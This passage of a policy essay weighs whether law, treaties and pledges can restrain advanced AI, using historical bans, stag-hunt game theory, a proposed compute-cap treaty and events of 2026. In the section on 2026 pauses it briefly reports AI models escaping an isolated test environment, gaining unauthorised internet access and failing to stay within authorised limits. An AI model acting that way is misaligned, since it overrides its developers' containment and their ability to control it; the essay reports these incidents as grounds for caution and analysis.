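The ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) has lasted much longer. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later banned it. The World Meteorological Organization says countries have now phased out 99 per cent of the substances that harm the ozone layer, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén*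 (2026).

This restraint cost money. Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool*, a critic's account from the time of the phase-out, itemised American costs that add up to between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion, the largest being for car air conditioning. The real costs seem to have been lower, as WRI's *Ozone Protection in the United States* found that many industries gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than anyone had expected.

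But DuPont, the largest producer, made a quarter of the world's CFCs and was already developing a replacement. Dialogue Earth reports that it had identified a leading substitute by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how chemical companies first opposed a binding treaty and then supported one. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that CFCs were becoming less profitable, and that an international ban offered DuPont a new market with better margins. The ban was therefore partly a business opportunity for DuPont, and it required restraint mainly from the many users who had to replace working equipment.

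*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* summarises evidence that some producers kept making CFC-11, one of the banned gases, after 2010. Scientists measured unexpected emissions between 2012 and 2017 and traced about 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because the gas escapes into the air and stays there for decades, so instruments in another country can detect emissions from an illegal factory. Later measurements showed emissions falling again.

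The treaty could survive this because the damage depends on the total amount of gas. Unusual weather made the Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 the largest in a decade, but *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that scientists still expect it to recover by the 2070s.

### Biological weapons

A biological weapons laboratory leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

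The convention still has 188 member states, and Imperiale and Casadevall know of no documented case since 1975 in which one state attacked another with a biological weapon. They credit the treaty with keeping people safe. Another explanation is that generals had little use for weapons that act slowly, depend on the wind and may infect their own side. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal. Countries that renounced these weapons may therefore have lost little. The ban failed to stop governments that did think the weapons valuable from developing them.

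### Nuclear weapons as evidence for both sides

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a better test than nuclear power, because a country can burn coal or gas instead of using nuclear power but has no substitute for nuclear weapons. They argue that this is why many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas cites the same history for the opposite purpose. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, and says that most were abandoned. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different country, 71 to 76 per cent ended without a lasting arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons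 in the 1970s.

Both accounts are accurate because they address different questions. Barnett and colleagues are right that restraint did not prevent the bomb from existing. The United States built it within about six years of the discovery of nuclear fission, and four other countries had done so by 1964. Still, not every capable country was forced to build one, as Maas points out. But many of those that refused were able to do so partly because an ally's nuclear weapons protected them, and some, such as South Korea and Taiwan, stopped under pressure from the United States.

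Which half of this history applies to AI depends on how many builders it would take to cause the outcome people fear. Suppose 30 countries could each build a technology, and each has a 75 per cent chance of refusing. On average, between seven and eight will build it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none will is 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600. Refusal at this rate would greatly limit the technology's spread but would be very unlikely to stop it from being built at all.

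### Bans that failed

Barnett and colleagues add three older examples of failed attempts to control a technology. Catholic monarchs in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship, but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption, software that keeps messages secret, as a munition. It also promoted the Clipper chip, a device that would have let officials read encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

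In each of these cases, the authorities kept using the technology they tried to deny to others. The monarchs used printing presses, Britain's factories kept their machines, and the American government encrypted its own messages. Denying others a technology is harder in one way than deliberate restraint, because the people denied it can see its benefits and have good reason to break the ban.

The failures are still relevant to the premise that nothing blocks every route. A country that renounced advanced AI would also need to stop others from building it. The examples suggest that this is especially hard when the essential part of a technology is information. A mechanic could carry the design of a spinning machine in his head, and once one copy of an encryption program was on the internet, anyone could download it.

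### What a list of cases can prove

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says that many need much more analysis. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet, and an unbuilt bomb, proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

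Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. They remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but weapons that nobody built get little attention and may leave no record. Historians who do notice one may assume that it could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas accepts that technical failure was sometimes the real reason, but in a few cases he finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

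Maas's own list may err in the other direction, since it includes cases in which nobody knowingly gave up a gain. Investors in England avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Electric cars lost out to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, which Maas attributes to petrol cars seeming more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further. Even 160 good cases would not show how often restraint succeeds without a count of the times people faced a similar temptation and gave in.

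### Comparing the conditions

To help identify what the successful cases have in common, the table gives rough judgements on five conditions, with advanced AI in the last row.

| Technology | Substitutes | Speed of payoff | Who captures the value | How visible it is | Is one failure enough for disaster? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | Months to years | Mostly the world at large | High | Possibly, as one country could disrupt the climate | No large-scale use since a 1974 proposal |
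| Nuclear power | Coal, gas, wind and solar | About a decade | Owners in part, the public in part | High | No, though one accident can devastate a region | Decades of refusal in some countries |
| Challenge trials | Ordinary trials | Months | Mostly the public | High | No | Slower and rarer, but still legal |
| Recombinant DNA | Few at first, then artificial genes | A few years | Scientists and companies | Low | People feared so, but evidence reassured them | Seven-month pause, strict rules until 1978 |
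| CFCs | Good ones within years | Immediate | Producers and users | High, through air samples | No, the damage builds up | Almost complete ban |
| Biological weapons | Other weapons | Years | States, if anyone | Low | Possibly, if a disease spreads | Widely accepted ban, with major cheating |
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection | Years | The state that has them | Medium | One bomb can destroy a city | Invented quickly, spread slowly |
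| Printing press | Copying by hand | Weeks | Printers and readers | Medium | No | Controls failed |
| Exported machinery | Hand work | A few years | Factory owners | Low, for designs | No | Controls failed |
| Encryption | Weaker encryption | Immediate | Users and software companies | Very low | No, but one published copy defeats a ban | Controls failed in five years |
| Advanced AI | People and narrower AI | Months to a few years | Developers and their customers | High for data centres, low for copied models | Disputed | Undecided |

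Ten cases are too few to establish which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. But no technology in the table stayed under control for long if it benefited its users quickly, lacked a good substitute and was easy to hide. Restraint lasted longest with geoengineering, nuclear power and CFCs, all of which have substitutes and are hard to conceal. No one has tried to exploit human cloning on a large scale, which fits the pattern in that its benefits would come slowly.

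Most countries have renounced biological weapons even though the weapons are easy to hide, probably because their military value is doubtful. The case of CFCs suggests that a substitute need not be ready when the argument over a ban starts. The prospect of a ban gave chemical companies a reason to finish developing a substitute.

Barnett and colleagues claim that people cannot forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages. None of the successful refusals compared here clearly contradicts this, but they barely test it, because few of the technologies that people resisted offered such an advantage to whoever was deciding.

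### How advanced AI compares

AI looks more like encryption than nuclear power in how quickly and profitably it can be developed. A contributor to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later. Korzekwa also expects AI's makers to capture its value more easily than those of nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that governments and companies have found it easier to abandon projects that needed many uncertain steps and earned nothing until the end, or that belonged to a single institution. Companies can sell AI at each stage of its development, and many are developing it.

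A taboo among researchers held back geoengineering for decades, but a similar taboo is much less likely to hold back AI. Geoengineering had almost no specialists when the taboo applied, whereas many thousands of people have already built careers in AI.

Stopping people from using nuclear power largely stopped its development, but the same might not be true of AI. Engineers had to build reactors to learn how to make them cheaper. An AI company can improve its models in private, though it may need customers to pay for the work. Korzekwa is very uncertain how much a limit on use would slow the development of dangerous systems.

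AI may differ most from these earlier technologies in how much failure the world could tolerate. The ozone layer recovers if countries remove 99 per cent of CFCs, but if 99 per cent of developers give up a dangerous kind of AI and one of the rest builds a system that nobody can control, the others' restraint has only delayed the danger. Korzekwa warns that if a single system could endanger the world, controls as successful as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

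But the same danger could make restraint easier if the people deciding believed it was real. Most of the harm from CFCs or coal falls on people other than the producer, whereas a system that escaped control would also harm its makers. A government that expected this would not be giving up a technology it thought would benefit it. Generals who feared that a disease would infect their own troops were in a similar position.

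AI is also more visible than encryption was, at least while a company is training it. The most capable models need large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Korzekwa notes, however, that an outsider may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. A finished model is a set of files, and if someone publishes it, other people can copy it as easily as they copied encryption software in the 1990s. A ban would therefore have to work before the model is published.

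## Can law and agreement hold back advanced AI?

Any ban on advanced AI would have to hold despite the temptation to break it. In the earlier example of two rivals, each did better by building, whether or not the other built, because building alone was worth 4 and holding back together only 3. That assumed the lone builder could safely enjoy its lead. If both rivals think a builder might lose control of its own AI, and so value building alone at only 2, neither gains by building while the other holds back.

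| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A builds | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B builds, A should still build, because 1 is better than 0. But if B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by building. So both rivals could end up building, or both could end up holding back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts.

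If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back brings A 3*p* on average, and building brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means when *p* is at least one half, so A does not need to trust B completely.

Inspections can make A confident enough that B is holding back. Suppose A puts the chance of that at 40 per cent, and so plans to build. Inspectors who would detect a secret project four times out of five then visit B and find nothing. The chance that B is holding back rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 77 per cent, and A does better to hold back too. Inspectors who detected only a third of secret projects would have raised the chance to 50 per cent, which is just enough. If A had started at 10 per cent, they would have needed to detect almost nine in ten secret projects to reach that level.

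Rivals who disagree about the danger have different payoffs. If B is sure it could control its AI, it still values building alone at 4 and will build regardless of what A does. If A knows this, it will build too, no matter how much it fears the technology.

Inspections can also help here by making cheating less rewarding. Suppose A would discover B's project with probability *d*, early enough to start its own. B's average payoff from cheating is then 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than 3 once *d* exceeds one third. B might then keep an agreement even if it shared none of A's fears.

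Trust is harder when there are more rivals. If one builder is enough to ruin the result, A needs at least an even chance that all the others will hold back. With five rivals who decide independently, each must be 87 per cent likely to hold back. With fifty, each must be almost 99 per cent likely.

### Few developers and scarce chips

So far, few rivals are competing to build advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. All four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

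Training a leading model also takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that could influence these companies could learn where new chips went. Electricity use would also help to reveal large data centres.

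The United States already uses this bottleneck against China. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. The rule shows that a government can restrict the supply of chips, but that buyers look for ways round the restrictions. It is meant to keep China behind and does not slow American companies.

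More efficient training would weaken control over chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needed 10,000 chips would need only about 120 four years later. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that yearly rate.

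A limit on training comes too late for an open model that anyone can already download. People can run it on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. If it were dangerous, governments would have to control how people used their computers, which would be much more intrusive than inspecting a few hundred data centres.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft agreement to limit training that borrowed principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues have since produced a far more detailed proposal. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely, which they think might take decades.

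The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council. The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table shows how long they would take if each performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

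| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden | More than two years |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 21 times as many operations as the upper limit would allow, and DeepSeek trained R1 with about four times as many. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones with that many operations.

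Coalition members would also have to find the chips that companies and governments already own. Scher and colleagues explain that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if new chips soon outnumber old ones. A thousand hidden H100s could exceed the upper limit in 12 days. Members would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips they monitored. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the owner was training a model or only running one.

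The treaty would ban some research too, because better methods could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Developers could still make specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars.

The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that tried to build superintelligence, and could then disrupt the project by other means. It would lift the restrictions only when certain conditions held, such as a record of several years of researchers solving problems in controlling AI.

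### Objections to the treaty

The ban on research is probably the treaty's weakest part, because research ideas can spread as easily as encryption software did. But without the ban, the computing needed for training would fall by a factor of 100 in just over four years, from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² for the same result. The treaty would not require anyone to approve or monitor a run of that size. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally bad, and that an approach to AI that needed far less computing could defeat their plan.

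The treaty would also leave the chips in place. A country that withdrew could start training at once, and the others might have little time to react. If the coalition destroyed the chips and closed the factories that make them, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject this option because people would lose the AI they already use.

Some critics fear that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater concentration of power. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and obey its makers. If it is decades away, the treaty would create the surveillance long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

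People would also lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets.

Scher and colleagues oppose the less demanding plan of waiting until AI looks dangerous before pausing. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and that more chips will have spread around the world by then. They also doubt that a pause by only one or two countries would be enough. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country might catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused.

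They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. To sign, both would have to value building alone at less than 3 in the table. They believe leaders who understood the danger would sign, and they suggest starting with small steps, such as sharing information. But leaders might study the evidence carefully and still conclude that the danger is small.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

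In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. It removed the promise on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. A developer that expects a rival to build advanced AI has much the same reason to build it too.

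When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it gave reasons besides competition. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. While the promise was in force, it led Anthropic to add protections against the misuse of its models for biological weapons, but adding them did not require the company to stop.

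Anthropic replaced the promise with two conditional ones. If it has a significant lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors with similarly capable models have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. This is a reasonable way to play a stag hunt, but if every company waits for the others to be careful, none will move first.

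OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some training and moved resources to safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, while that run was still on hold.

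OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

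These decisions bound only OpenAI, which could reverse them at any time. On 23 October it announced that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified that the company fixed them. A rival deciding whether to hold back would need better and faster information than this.

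The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" and the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could bind only those who chose to follow them. The essay called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who have since started work.

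On 30 November Amodei published a sequel and said that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

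Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, and six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, so the pause set the company back by less than six weeks.

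Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else had seen the original schedule. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market flotation documents, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. But the postponed product was for 2027, and the company continued to sell new models, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

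Investors did not seem to object to the essay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it came out, though index funds also had to buy them that day. If caution attracts customers, staff or investors, companies gain more by holding back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this already happens in recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

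This may spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it is a weaker reason to expect a company to give up its lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to do the same.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government has mostly refused to slow AI down. In September 2026 President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that broke it would risk little more than embarrassment.

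Trump was no keener on international rules. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said AI needed careful handling but that the United States would not let any "globalist" regulation stifle it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that at the same summit China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

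The two governments have agreed on some smaller steps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes their September plan for regular talks, and they also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Before the Shenzhen summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

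None of this limits what either country may build, but the talks could affect what each side believes. If a government learned about its rival's accidents as well as its own, it might think that building alone was more dangerous. Shared testing methods would also help inspectors if the two countries ever agreed on limits. For now, their dispute over chips makes cooperation harder. China objected strongly to the American rule of 16 November and threatened countermeasures two days before the presidents met.

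### Slowing AI or forbidding it

A law can shape AI by requiring developers to take precautions, slow it by making them wait, or forbid them to build it at all. By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws of the first type, requiring leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, though not all of these laws were in force yet.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more, and can have a model withdrawn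 from the European market.

These duties have no end date, and they apply to any company that offers its models in Europe. But a company could train and use a model in Texas without offering it to Europeans. The European threshold is also ten times the treaty's upper limit, and a developer that crosses it has extra duties but does not have to stop.

No law or treaty in force forbids companies to build advanced AI. Governments do ban some uses. The European Union, for example, bans "social scoring", in which authorities rate people by their behaviour. American export controls can slow a particular country's AI development, but they don't ban AI either.

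Amodei wants the United States to go further. The law he outlines would let regulators block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work.

A waiting period would delay advanced AI without preventing it. Suppose companies produced a new generation of models every six months and could do nothing useful during a 75-day wait for each one. Ten generations would then take about seven years instead of five. In practice the delay would be shorter, because people could carry on with much of the work themselves.

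Amodei does not want to go as far as a ban, and calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can make it safe. His views on benefits and safety suggest that he values building AI more highly than Scher and colleagues do. His concern about authoritarian states depends on what rivals would do, so an agreement that China verifiably kept would answer it.

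Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risks very small (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a law in one country could not provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

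## If refusal only delays AI, does it still matter?

Lifland's slowdown and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose are both meant to last until people can build advanced AI safely. Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone can do more than postpone advanced AI, arguing that banning a technology will "only delay the inevitable". Even if every ban eventually fails, the years before it fails could be valuable.

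### When a small yearly risk becomes a certainty

Suppose a ban leaves a 5 per cent chance each year that someone builds advanced AI. The chance that nobody has built it after 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. After 100 years it is 0.6 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. A stricter ban that halved the yearly chance would double the average wait from 20 years to 40, but someone would still build it in the end.

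Hellman reasoned the same way about nuclear deterrence in *Nuclear War*, an essay written during the Cold War, comparing it to Russian roulette. A person who plays once a day with a 600-chambered revolver has only about a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month, but will certainly die if they never stop. Hellman thought that even destroying every nuclear weapon would not remove the danger, since people would still know how to make new ones. A ban on AI would have a similar weakness, because the research already exists.

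This reasoning assumes that the yearly chance does not keep falling. When the yearly chances are small, the probability that nobody ever builds the technology is roughly *e*⁻ˢ, where *e* is about 2.718 and *s* is the sum of the yearly chances. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent a year for the first ten years, 2.5 per cent for the next ten, and halves again in each later decade. The chances add up to 0.5 in the first decade, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third, so the total approaches 1 but never passes it. The probability that nobody ever builds the technology is then about *e*⁻¹, or 37 per cent, even though there is some risk every year.

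The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year, and people reduce it each year to 80 per cent of the previous year's level, the total risk for all time is 5 per cent.

An event can be certain to happen eventually even if its yearly chance keeps falling, as long as the chance falls slowly enough. If the chance is 5 per cent in the first year, half the first year's figure in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit and the event is certain to happen eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that after a million years there is still a 49 per cent chance that the event has not happened, so this kind of inevitability has no bearing on anyone's plans.

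One year's events can also change the next year's chance. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", and he was wrong. The Strategist argues that war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A serious AI accident might similarly lead governments to enforce a ban more strictly. But as training gets cheaper, enforcement would have to become stricter just to keep the yearly chance from rising.

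### What could make the risk fall for good

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, one shaped by competition as the spread of farming was:

- A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate states do the same by agreement.
- A strong defensive advantage could let a society ignore its competitors, because they would be unable to conquer or displace it.

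If competition always prevails when all three are absent, their chances of failing give a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi does not put numbers into this formula. As an illustration, suppose the three chances on the right are 70, 60 and 80 per cent. Their product is about 34 per cent. This is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition, or might later break up. Assadi adds that the result should be lower if humanity might die out or lose power to AI first. With a 20 per cent chance of that, the result falls to about 27 per cent.

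He wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. If the three chances of failure are equal, the product is below 5 per cent only when each condition has a better than 63 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it failed. But someone who thinks competition could remain weak without any of the three conditions can reject the bound.

The formula also concerns who or what directs the future, which is a different question from whether anyone builds advanced AI. A strong defensive advantage might let a country live safely without AI, but it would not stop another country from building it. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, who could remain hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships able to reach them. Their isolation did not stop people elsewhere from farming.

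Some routes to the other two conditions would require advanced AI. Assadi suggests that AGI systems could enforce laws and preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely, since software need not age or die. One country might also use AI to grow so fast that it could conquer the rest. These routes may control competition once advanced AI exists, but they cannot prevent its development.

Small groups can coordinate without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. They could see who was in the wrong spot, which is much easier than seeing what another country's computers are doing.

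Assadi discusses a proposal for climate treaties that would also suit an AI treaty, in which each country deposits a large sum that it loses if it cheats. In the earlier example, where cheating raised a rival's payoff from 3 to 4, a rival certain to lose a deposit worth more than 1 would have no reason to cheat. But someone still has to detect the cheating. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that appeared to inspect nuclear warheads correctly but secretly did not. The winning program could make an object containing very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

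### A single world authority

Bostrom thinks that what he calls a *singleton* could keep evolution in check. A singleton is a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere upheld and enforced.

He first argues that a country acting alone may fail. If it taxes the most efficient digital minds to protect those that still have friendships and hobbies, the protected minds may do well within the country. But the country will produce less than a rival without the tax, so competition between countries will undo what the tax achieved. A government that foresees this may drop the tax before any rival has overtaken it. A singleton could keep the tax because it would have no outside rivals.

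Bostrom also considers preventing the ruthlessly efficient minds from arising. He rejects this as a complete solution because new kinds could emerge through learning or combining existing minds, and because some people alive today would already choose to live that way. Preventing every case might require banning all experiments, whereas taxes and subsidies would let harmless or useful variety survive.

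The same reasoning applies to a permanent ban on advanced AI, which would fail if one country outside it could build the technology. Even a world authority would permanently lower the yearly chance of someone building it only if the authority lasted. If it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century.

Making it more stable creates another danger. Bostrom warns that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would see no better way of life to copy. Even a well-meaning world government might decay without competition, as old companies and legal systems sometimes do. If competition shapes history as strongly as the argument for a singleton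 assumes, attempts to create one may achieve little. Assadi suggests strengthening coordination between states may be more promising.

A permanent ban is much more dangerous than a temporary one because it needs an authority that nobody can remove, whereas a 20-year delay needs only an agreement that lasts 20 years.

### Changing which technology comes first

Delay can be useful if it changes the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. If a dangerous technology is five years away and the protection against it is eight, slowing the dangerous one by four years reverses their order, but slowing both by four years leaves it unchanged.

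Drago argues that people can often choose which technologies to develop first. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," he writes, and he sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. His main example is renewable energy. When it could not compete with coal and oil on price, governments subsidised it and investors paid for its development. As companies produced more, they learned to make it more cheaply, until it became competitive.

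This shows that deliberate support can make an uneconomic technology profitable. It is a weaker example of getting the protection first, because renewable energy became cheap long after fossil fuels had begun warming the planet. We may not have that long with AI, which is why Drago wants assistive tools to become competitive before automation spreads.

A blanket delay on AI development might also slow safety research, because researchers often need capable AI to study how it fails or to build defences against it. Exemptions for safety work and specialised AI would help, though the same research can advance both safety and AI capabilities.

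Time may be as useful to governments as to engineers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A two-year delay could give a legislature time to pass a law it had already started drafting, but would do little for one that had not begun.

### What waiting costs

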